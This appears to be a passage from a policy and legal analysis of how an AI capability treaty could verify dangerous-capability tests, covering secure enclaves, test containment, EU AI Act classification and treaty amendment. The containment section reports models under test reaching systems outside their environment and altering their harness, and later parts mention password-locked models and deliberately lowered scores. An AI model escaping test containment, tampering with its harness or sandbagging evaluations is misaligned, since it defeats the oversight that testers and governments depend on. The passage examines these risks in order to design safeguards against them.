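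Model size and speed limit these tests less than they did. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart reported that Nvidia's protected mode worked on only one chip at a time, which was not enough for the largest models. Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing, describes running a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight chips. The overhead was 33–38%, mostly because testers were also examining the model's internal workings. On ordinary work, the protection adds about 5–7%. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does.

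Security against governments is a bigger problem. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several kinds of attack that researchers have found on enclaves, although users can refuse to send data to versions with known flaws. Scher and Thiergart write that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. A state that hosts the machine can take it apart in a laboratory. China would also be relying on American chips. The parties could put the machine in a data centre that both have inspected, as *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes. They could also borrow a method from warhead inspectors, who pick one device at random to use and dismantle another to inspect it.

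Cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker and would keep the model's weights secret, but the developer would still see the test questions, because it has to run the model. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), an earlier system proved the outputs of a model with 400 billion parameters, but took about 72 times as long per chip as an ordinary system to process a prompt.

Even a perfectly secure enclave would make some mistakes harder to find, because it would hide the kind of logs that exposed the software fault in the Llama exercise. Before the real test, the parties should run a harmless practice test on the same machine and read all its logs. Further training and repeated changes to the harness are also difficult when both sides have to approve every piece of code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals might eventually build an AI "evaluations bot" that could do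 this work in private and report only the result, but both sides would then have to trust that model too.

Different dangers call for different mixtures of these methods.

| Danger | Workable approach today | Main thing left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Harmless laboratory tasks that each side's experts have accepted in private | The tasks are good proxies |
| Nuclear weapons | Sealed national tests with fingerprints and unlabelled control models | The state tests its own models honestly |
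| Hacking | A jointly written program that builds new simulated networks, run in an enclave for closed models | The enclave's chips and operator |

The nuclear test is the weakest in the table because a rival state never sees the questions. Whether a verdict based on secret criteria can bind anyone is a separate legal problem.

### Keeping the test itself from doing harm

A capability test can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. In 2026, models under test reached computer systems outside the test environment several times, including when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A treaty would add to this risk by having laboratories in several countries run the strongest models without safeguards and try to draw out their full capabilities.

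The treaty should therefore give every laboratory containment duties:

- **Isolation.** The test network has no connection to the outside, and testers simulate any internet services the model needs. An independent team tries to break out before the first test.
- **Supervision.** Somebody watches every run and can stop it at once. The laboratory stores its logs where the model cannot alter them.
- **Limits.** The test plan sets how many copies of the model may run at the same time.
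- **Custody.** The version without safeguards stays on listed machines, and the laboratory deletes it afterwards. Dangerous answers stay in encrypted storage that opens only with keys from both parties, in case of a dispute.
- **Notice.** The laboratory reports any escape to the treaty body and the affected country within hours.

Prompt notice matters because an escape from an American laboratory into a Chinese network would look like an American attack. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would be an obvious way to send the notice. The treaty should suspend a laboratory after an escape until it has fixed the cause, and punish concealment much more severely, so that staff have a reason to report quickly.

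An enclave's secrecy conflicts with supervision, because hiding the test from the machine's operator also hides what the model is doing. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help with containment, because it would halt if a model altered its own harness or test environment. But the checks they describe happen when the software loads, so they would have to be repeated to catch a change during a run. A simpler safeguard is to let the host monitor every attempted connection without seeing its contents, and cut the power if the machine tries to contact anything outside the test.

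## Giving test results legal force

A developer under a capability treaty needs to know whether its model is covered and since when. A test score records only what a laboratory got the model to do on a certain day, so the law has to specify which results create a duty and when that duty begins.

### The gap between ability and duty

Suppose a treaty covers any model that scores at least 40% on a set of hacking tasks. A hypothetical model might reach that point like this:

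1. **1 March.** Training ends. With the right tools the model could score 58%, but nobody has built those tools yet.
2. **10 April.** The developer tests the model carefully with the methods of the day and gets 31%. It releases the model on 1 May.
3. **12 September.** An outside laboratory gets 58% with a new harness. A second laboratory reproduces the result on 3 October.
4. **20 October.** The treaty body announces that the model is covered, with duties from 19 November.

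If the law treats the model as covered from 1 March, the developer broke the rules for months with no way of knowing. If coverage starts on 19 November, the public had unrestricted use of the model for 202 days. Backdating the duty would only let a state punish the developer for that use, not undo it.

A treaty can avoid this choice by using different dates for different purposes. The duty to restrict a model should start when the developer receives formal notice. A state can order a developer to withdraw a model it released lawfully, much as regulators recall products, because withdrawal is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. Penalties should depend on what the developer knew and did at the time. If the developer had seen a score of 58% in April and reported 31%, the state could punish the false report without a court having to decide when the model "gained" its ability.

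A rule that penalised developers only for what they knew would reward them for not testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and are not required to disclose these as decisions. The law should therefore also penalise a developer for skipping tests the treaty's annex requires. A developer that did those tests honestly and found nothing would have a complete defence.

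None of this helps with an open model. By October thousands of people could have copies, and a notice to the developer would not reach them.

### How the EU classifies models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", chiefly to assess and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 and *Recital 111* both define as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

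A developer would struggle to determine by itself whether its model meets this definition. It would need to know which tests to use, how well its rivals' models perform on them, and how close counts as a match. On a literal reading, a model could also stop qualifying as soon as a competitor released a better one. The recital adds that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, but the developer needs to know before then whether its model qualifies.

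The Act's drafters dealt with this by adding a presumption, a conclusion the law draws from one fact unless somebody disproves it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

A common approximation for a standard language model lets a developer check this in advance:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

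where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. If that larger run takes 60 days at a steady pace, it crosses the line on day 50, but the developer knew that it would when it approved the budget.

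The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

1. **Notification.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate computing power well in advance. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that notice can therefore fall due before training ends.
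2. **Rebuttal.** The developer may argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class.
3. **Designation.** The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can do this for a model below the compute line.
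4. **Reassessment.** The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to look again after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons.
5. **Publication.** The Commission must publish a list of models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission designates models using seven criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, including size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A treaty on weapons should leave out the number of users, because a model with ten users is dangerous if one of them is building a weapon.

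### What the presumption adds

A developer above the compute threshold knows it is covered until the Commission accepts its arguments against coverage. Nobody has to test the model first, so the duty can begin during training. The developer carries the burden of proof, which is sensible because it has the model and the test records.

The Act is less clear than it looks for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A model that is as capable as the best ones falls into the class under Article 51 even if its developer used far less compute than that and the Commission has never designated it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, but may not be able to tell that it has. A treaty could fix this by covering models below the compute threshold only from the day of a formal decision, while requiring developers to report any test result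 above the capability threshold.

Under Article 52, rebuttal concerns whether the model presents systemic risks, whereas Orrick describes the Commission's guidelines as requiring the developer to rebut the presumption of high-impact *capabilities*. A developer whose large training run went badly could rebut the presumption of capabilities because its model is weak. The systemic-risk test might also exempt a very capable model that its developer considers harmless because of its filters. A capability treaty should therefore accept only proof that the model is weak, in the form of a finding by a designated laboratory under the full elicitation standard. A developer could not produce that finding before training ended, so the model would stay covered throughout training.

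Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal and does not state whether the developer's duties pause in the meantime. If a treaty left these points open, developers would have good reason to file long rebuttals. The treaty should keep the duties in force until a rebuttal succeeds and require the treaty body to answer within a fixed time.

In a collection of AI definitions from Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues call the Act's definition of systemic risk vague because it covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Older kinds of software can also discriminate or mislead, so it is unclear whether those harms count when a general-purpose model causes them. Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by naming a particular weapon or ability.

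The European Commission tried to add certainty with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began. The guidelines include a second compute threshold, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images from text or video from text. But a model below that threshold can also qualify, and one above it can be excluded if it does only one narrow job, such as turning speech into text.

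Lenhart and colleagues note that the Commission can change guidelines much more easily than it can change the Act, but that this leaves developers with somewhat less certainty. They also find it curious that the guidelines never explain what "competently" means, although the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A treaty with a similar gap would leave laboratories to decide what level of skill counts as competent.

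### The EU record so far

*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission page, explains that developers of the most advanced models had to comply with the Act from 2 August 2025, but that the Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave developers two extra years to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. A treaty will need a similar transition for models that exist when it takes effect.

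In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

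Much less is public about the classification procedure. As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published its list of models, any designation or any ruling on a rebuttal. Developers may be notifying the Commission and complying without contesting classification. But outsiders cannot yet tell how strong a rebuttal has to be to succeed, or whether the Commission would designate a model against its developer's wishes.

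The procedure also starts with whatever the developer chooses to declare. The Future Society and other groups make this complaint in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about compute and evaluation results. A treaty would need that capacity even more, because some of the developers would belong to rival governments.

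### What criminal law demands

The EU can tolerate a somewhat uncertain definition because a developer that is wrongly covered only has to do risk assessments and paperwork. A treaty that bans a model would probably require each state to make it a crime to build, keep or pass on that model, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. Courts are much stricter about uncertain definitions when people could go to prison.

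The principle of legality requires a state to define a crime before punishing anyone for it, and the definition must have been in force when the person acted and clear enough for people to know what to avoid. The principle appears in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Chinese law also allows criminal punishment only for acts it expressly defines as crimes. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague to give fair notice.

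In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how risky it was. The Court did not object to phrases such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did. But an offence of training a model that "could give serious help" with a weapon looks uncomfortably like the provision the Court struck down, because a jury would have to imagine users, tools and prompts that did not exist when the developer acted.

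An engineer who trained the hypothetical model described earlier would have a strong defence to a charge dated 1 March, because she could not have known about a harness that somebody built in the summer. The state could fairly prosecute her for keeping the model in use after 19 November, since by then she had a notice naming the model and the date.

### When a court narrows the treaty's words

Legislators often copy a treaty's definition into national law word for word. The United States did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a toxic chemical partly as one that *can* cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its effect on living things. The definition covers chemicals not yet invented, and a capability clause for AI is attractive because it could cover future models in the same way. The definition exempts chemicals intended for peaceful purposes.

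*Bond v. United States* (2014) showed what can go wrong. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her friend was pregnant by her husband. She spread two irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and door handle of the friend, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

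The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Six justices held that the law did not reach a purely local assault, because Congress had not clearly shown that it wanted to take over a matter states normally handle. They relied partly on what people ordinarily mean by "chemical weapon". The other three justices thought the law's words plainly covered what Bond did, but that Congress had no power to go so far.

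The justices couldn't agree on what the definition covered, although it was precise by the standards of AI policy. Judges could likewise disagree about a statute that bans any model able to give "serious help" with weapons, if a prosecutor used it against a student who had retrained an open model at home. A judge might well narrow the statute to spare the student, and the American law would then cover less than the treaty other governments had signed. Congress could reduce this risk by stating expressly which small-scale conduct it means to include and exempting ordinary research. The case is a limited guide, because the decision depended on the American division of power between the states and the federal government, and a company selling a model worldwide is not a local matter.

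### Findings made after ratification

When a legislature approves a treaty, it cannot yet read the list of models that a treaty body will draw up five years later.

The closest American case concerns the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on. At their meetings, the parties decided how much each country could use and how it should take existing stocks into account. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had permitted more new production than those decisions allowed.

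In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the parties' decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that American courts could enforce. The court said any other reading would raise serious constitutional questions, because an international body would in effect be making American law without Congress.

On that reasoning, an announcement by an AI treaty body would not by itself bind a developer in California. An American agency would have to adopt it, using power that Congress had granted. The court was interpreting one protocol and one statute, so a treaty that expressly made findings binding might fare better. But it would raise the constitutional question that the court avoided, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would certainly bring that challenge. A safer approach would be for the agency to issue its own order within,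 say, 14 days of each finding.

The statute also needs to state the agency's power clearly. For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress has given an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term, judges check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

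*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with electric motors. A statute required the energy department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not expressly authorize it to define "small". The department included motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued over the inclusion of motors above one horsepower. In 2011 a court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would choose the better of the two sides' readings.

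"Serious help" is at least as ambiguous as "small". If a statute used the phrase and an agency defined it as doubling a novice's success rate, a developer could argue in court that it means tripling. Congress can largely prevent such challenges by telling the agency to define the term, choose the tests and adopt the treaty body's findings. A narrow grant of authority may not be enough, since permission to update a compute threshold might not let the agency switch to test scores. A very broad grant could be challenged for a different reason, because Congress must give an agency some guidance, and some justices want it to give more. The statute should therefore name the dangers and the kind of evidence that counts, and let the agency set the numbers.

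### Secret tests and public duties

Some of the best tests for weapons-related capabilities will have to stay secret, and developers will object that they cannot obey a rule they aren't allowed to read. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar complaint in the *Heinrich* case (2009).

In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and staff made him leave the aircraft. An EU regulation prohibited certain items in the cabin, but the list was in an annex that the EU had never published. The European Court of Justice held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out exactly what the law requires of them.

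EU aviation law did allow some secrets, including the performance criteria and acceptance tests for security equipment, but the Court found that a list of items passengers could not carry was not one of them. An AI treaty can make the same distinction. The exam questions can stay secret, like the acceptance tests for a scanner, because a developer doesn't need to see them to know what it must do, as long as its duties are public. A notice could identify the model by the hash of its weights, state which published threshold the model crossed, and give the fingerprint of the sealed test and the date the duties begin.

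The developer still needs a way to challenge a finding based on questions it has not seen. In some national security cases, Britain and Canada use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who examine secret evidence on a person's behalf but cannot discuss it with them. Similarly, the developer could choose a cleared expert from an agreed list to check the questions, the marking and the logs. Because this protects the developer less than an open hearing would, a state should not jail anyone for a model's score on a secret test, but only for disobeying a public order based on that score.

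### Three legal designs

Drafters can give a test result legal force in three ways, and a treaty can use a different one for each duty.

| Design | What happens after a high score | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | The duty begins at once, with no further decision | Fast, and no government can block it | A faulty test binds the developer until somebody corrects it |
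| Formal listing | The treaty body publishes a decision with reasons, a starting date and a right of appeal | The developer knows where it stands | Takes weeks or months |
| Consultation | The governments discuss the result | Easy to agree to | The developer has no duty at all |

Automatic legal effect suits a duty to report. A developer whose model scores above the threshold would have to tell its government within two weeks, as in the EU, even if it doubts the score. A mistaken report does little harm, and the developer can correct it later. Automatic effect suits a duty to declare a large training run for the same reasons.

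A developer would need a licence to release a model or continue training it only once the treaty body had listed the model, but the law can impose a temporary standstill before then. The developer would hold back the release as soon as one laboratory reported a high score, and the treaty body would have perhaps 60 days to list the model or lift the standstill. Without a deadline, a government could keep a rival's product off the market by not deciding.

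Consultation suits cases without a valid test result, such as when one government suspects another of having an undeclared model, or when a new danger appears for which nobody has agreed a threshold. Washington and Beijing could use their incident channel for this. Consultation would be a poor way to enforce an agreed threshold, because the government whose company had crossed it could prolong the talks until the model was out of date.

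A ban requires the most certainty, though not simply because it costs the most. Let *p* be the probability that a model is really above the threshold, *H* the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model alone and *W* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is worthwhile on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If the possible harm, *H*, is 100 and a report costs 1, a 1% suspicion justifies requiring the report. A ban that costs 100 requires a 50% suspicion. But if *H* is 10,000, a 1% suspicion justifies even the ban, so someone who fears a catastrophe could use this arithmetic to justify banning nearly anything.

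The standstill addresses most of that worry, because it prevents release while the laboratories work and is far less burdensome than a permanent ban. A ban also destroys the model and carries criminal penalties, and a 1% suspicion does not justify imprisoning people. Governments would leave a treaty that destroyed their companies' best models by mistake.

A ban should require two laboratories to find separately that a model is above the threshold. With the scatter in the reading-comprehension example, and if the laboratories' errors were independent, requiring a second result would lower a harmless model's chance of being wrongly banned from 20% to 4%, but raise a dangerous model's chance of escaping the ban from 20% to 36%. The treaty body could still require a licence for models that only one laboratory had placed above the threshold.

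Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that capability alone does not put a provider in breach. A provider breaches the ban if it intends the system for that purpose, or if it sells one that lacks reliable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

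A weapons treaty that bans the capability itself needs the longer procedure. This wording would set a behavioural red line instead, though governments may want to copy it because it spares companies with good filters.

| Duty | When it begins | What a state can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Report | When the developer plans a run above the compute line or sees a score above the threshold | Silence, a false report or skipping the required tests |
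| Licence | On notice of one laboratory's high score | Releasing the model or continuing training without permission |
| Ban | On the date in the published listing, after two laboratories agree | Keeping, running or passing on the listed version after that date |

An appeal should go to a panel that includes technical experts, and the restriction should stay in force until the panel rules. The developer could argue that the laboratory tested the wrong version, did not follow the annex or taught the model the ability during further training. The Commission is working on comparable safeguards for its own fines. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that cover the use of independent experts in evaluations and the developer's procedural rights before a penalty.

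A developer might also remove the ability and ask for its model back. The treaty body should treat the altered weights as a new model with a new hash and test them from the beginning. The old version would stay on the list, because somebody may still have a copy. For an unchanged model, the EU's six-month wait and requirement to give new reasons would stop a developer from repeating the same appeal. The developer should not have to wait if it can show that the original test was faulty.

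## Keeping the tests and the list of covered models up to date

A finding that a model is below the threshold can go out of date within months, as the developer updates the model, other people build better tools for it, and the test stops working. A sound finding that a model is above the threshold lasts longer, because an unchanged model doesn't lose abilities.

### How a test wears out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test made by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about fourteen months later. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the tier. The corrected version from June 2026 has 43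 problems instead of the original 50, and the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. At least 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, were therefore faulty. If the checks rejected every correct solution to those tasks, a flawless programmer would score 84%. A treaty that covered models scoring 85% or more would then miss every model that solved the tasks without memorised answers, though it might cover one that had memorised the answers the checks expect.

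| Fault in the test | Effect on scores | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | Nearly every model scores near the top | Harmless models become covered |
| Wrong answers or faulty marking | Good work counts as failure | Perhaps no model is covered |
| Questions seen in training | Scores rise without any new ability | Models that memorised the answers become covered |
| Questions known to a developer that wants a low score | Scores fall on those questions only | A dangerous model escapes |

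Most tests are proxies for the danger, so a model that passes a saturated test may not need to be covered. If a test measured the danger itself, saturation would do no harm, because every model that passed ought to be covered. Under the specimen clause for biological weapons, every new model would have to go through a laboratory trial with human participants once the written test was saturated.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check for saturation, inspect questions by hand where they can, and keep questions or answers private. Testers can also detect leaks by holding some questions back. Suppose they write two sets of 100 equally hard questions and use only one. If a later model scores 70% on the used set and 60% on the unused set, it may have memorised some answers, but chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13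 points. With 400 questions in each set, that margin falls to under 7 points.

Replacing an old test can accidentally move the threshold. If the new questions are harder, a model that scored 40% on the old test might score 26% on the new one. The testers should therefore run both tests on the same reference models and set the new cut-off at the score equivalent to the old one. In this example, a cut-off of 40% would become 26%. They can do this only while the old test still separates models near the threshold, so they need to prepare the replacement before it stops doing so.

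### When to test a model again

A covered model needs no further test for the same ability unless its developer challenges the finding, so most retests will involve models that scored below the threshold. Four kinds of event should trigger a retest.

**Time.** If better prompts and tools add *r* points a month to an unchanged model's score, a model that scores *x* will reach a cut-off of *T* after

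*t* = (*T* − *x*) / *r*

months. Testers can estimate *r* by running last year's models with this year's tools. With a cut-off of 40% and a gain of 1.5 points a month, a model at 31% needs another test after six months and a model at 10% after twenty. The annex should set a maximum of perhaps a year, because gains also come in jumps.

**Added training.** The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or after six months' worth of further training and better elicitation. A fourfold threshold is too coarse for a treaty, since a few good examples were often enough to unlock the password-locked models. Any further training on a listed subject should trigger a test of that subject, and a 10% increase in total compute should trigger a full assessment.

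When somebody shows that a new harness raises a tested model's score by more than the guard band, testers should try it on other models below the threshold.

If an incident shows that a model helped a user do something its last test suggested it could not, the test probably missed an ability.

This example follows a hypothetical closed model for a year, starting from a score of 31% on the hacking test. A full test covers help with weapons, hacking and self-replication. The six-month trigger is counted from the most recent full test.

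| Date | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Training ends | Full |
| 14 March | The developer adds 12% more training | Full |
| 2 May | An outside team publishes a better hacking harness | Hacking only |
| 20 July | A criminal uses the model in an unexpectedly skilled break-in | Hacking only |
| 14 September | Six months have passed since the last full test | Full |
| 3 November | The developer releases another version with 15% more training | Full |

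The four full tests and two partial ones add up to 14 tests of single abilities. The six hacking tests among them would cost about $252,000 in computing at AISI's prices. That is slightly more than the American centre's reported budget would provide for each notable American model, and it doesn't include testing for weapons help. Testers also could not run an eight-week laboratory trial four times a year, so they would have to repeat the written test and hold a new trial only if the score had risen.

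A short screening test for new versions would save a good deal of testing. If the March and November versions showed no improvement on it, the model would need full tests only on 10 January and 10 July. Including the two partial tests, the model would undergo eight tests of single abilities, plus the two screenings. However, a short test is more likely to miss a small but important gain.

### When the model is already public

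A developer can update or withdraw a closed model. If the developer has published the weights, other people can keep improving the model, and the developer may never know. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A weapons treaty should instead hold people responsible for any version they train past the capability threshold, however little compute they use.

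If a later test puts an open model above the threshold, the treaty body can still list it. Governments can then order download sites to remove it, order cloud companies to stop running it, and forbid anyone to share copies. These measures would make the model harder to find and use at scale, but they wouldn't reach copies on private computers or in countries outside the treaty.

A hash identifies only exact copies, so changing a few weights would be enough to evade a listing based on the hash alone. The listing should therefore cover every model built from the listed weights until a laboratory finds that a particular version lacks the ability.

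The rest of the response would have to be defensive. The treaty body could warn software companies about the attacks the model can carry out, or companies that make DNA to order about the sequences its users might request. A warning before the public listing would give these companies some time to prepare, since attackers could learn from the listing which model to download.

Because nobody can recall an open model, it needs a much wider margin before release. At a gain of 1.5 points a month, a model will improve by 36 points over two years. If the cut-off is 40% and the parties want an open model to stay below it for two years, they could allow open release only for models that score 4% or less. Companies that publish their weights would fight such a rule, and the estimate behind it is rough. But a six-month margin would be enough only if somebody could withdraw the model after six months.

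### Three ways to change the annex

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to update its schedules, which list chemicals for declaration and inspection, after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed, and the schedules did not include it. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the original negotiations because they feared exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. An AI treaty could have similar gaps if a government discovers a dangerous ability and decides that naming it would be too risky.

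Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an ordinary amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Technical changes to most of the annexes follow a simpler procedure:

1. The head of the OPCW evaluates the proposal within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
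3. All parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If anyone objects, the full conference of parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of it.

A change takes about a year if each stage runs its full length and nobody objects. The Novichok change took longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of agents on 16 October 2018, and the Council recommended this on 14 January 2019. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that Russia had submitted a rival list with five elements, which the Council rejected in February, largely because one element did not meet the criteria. In April, Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went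 to the conference.

Russia dropped the disputed element in September, and the conference adopted both proposals together on 27 November. According to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Without an objection, they could have taken effect about eight months earlier. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives a later date, 5 February 2021, for Canada, which was one of the sponsors.

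The objection turned a technical question into a bargain, but the result was not bad. The final list included another Novichok and two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had once studied. Washington and Beijing would probably bargain over AI tests in the same way, with each proposing tests for abilities in which the other's models were ahead.

The new list was out of date almost immediately. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and laboratories found an agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. It was still illegal as a weapon, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical meant for a prohibited purpose and uses the schedules only to decide what to inspect. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, with a general duty not to build models for mass killing and an annex of tests.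 The general duty would be too vague to support a prosecution, but it would let a party demand consultations or a new test when a model showed an ability the annex didn't cover.

With six months' notice, parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the limits on chemicals it already controls, and the changes bind even states that vote against them. The *Montreal Protocol* requires the parties to seek consensus first and allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The London Amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), also requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that such decisions bind all parties, normally six months after the UN circulates them.

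In practice the last stage takes about eight months. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on adjustments on 7 December 1995 that took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). In September 2007 they agreed to phase out HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, faster, and this became binding on 14 May 2008 (IISD, 2008). Controlling a new group of chemicals takes a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed on one such amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019 (UK Treaty Series, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024).

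| Procedure | What a reluctant state can do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full amendment (Kigali) | Refuse to ratify | 26 months after agreement |
| Simplified change (Novichoks) | Object, which sends the proposal to the conference | 600 days from proposal |
| Adjustment by vote (ozone) | Try to win over a third of the votes or half of either group | About 14 months, including notice |
| Majority with opt-out | Exempt itself | Months |
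| Technical body alone | Complain afterwards | Days or weeks |

Whaling shows the problem with letting governments opt out of new rules. Members of the International Whaling Commission can exempt themselves from a new rule by objecting in time. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. In an AI treaty, the government whose company had the newly covered model would have the most reason to opt out, and the rule would have little effect without that government.

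Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have a say in modifying their agreement, so that the parties can respond quickly. They would give control to an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China. Two governments can act faster than 193 only if they agree with each other.

Even the ozone procedure takes about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted as a test, so a treaty should use different procedures for different parts of the text. The technical body could replace questions, correct marking and approve new tools alone, as long as its published results on reference models showed that the threshold had not moved. A party could object, but the new test would stay in use while the objection was considered. Changing the threshold itself would take a vote like the one for ozone, with separate majorities among the states that host leading developers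 and among the others. If only the United States and China were in the first group, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both. Adding a new ability to the treaty would need a full amendment.

### Settling a disputed result

When two laboratories disagree, or a developer disputes a finding, a third laboratory should act as referee. The treaty body could choose it by lot from the laboratories with the best recent grades, excluding those in countries involved in the dispute. Unlike a chemical sample, which inspectors have to split, a model's weights can be copied exactly, so the referee can test the same version the other laboratories tested.

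The referee should try to reproduce the higher score on new questions, as any second laboratory would. Its finding should be final unless new evidence appears. Otherwise a developer could keep asking for tests until one put its model below the threshold. For example, if a model averages 84, the threshold is 80, and scores vary between laboratories as much as they did in the reading-comprehension exercise, each new laboratory has a 20% chance of scoring the model below the threshold. Five tests, each by a different laboratory, would give a 67% chance of at least one such score.

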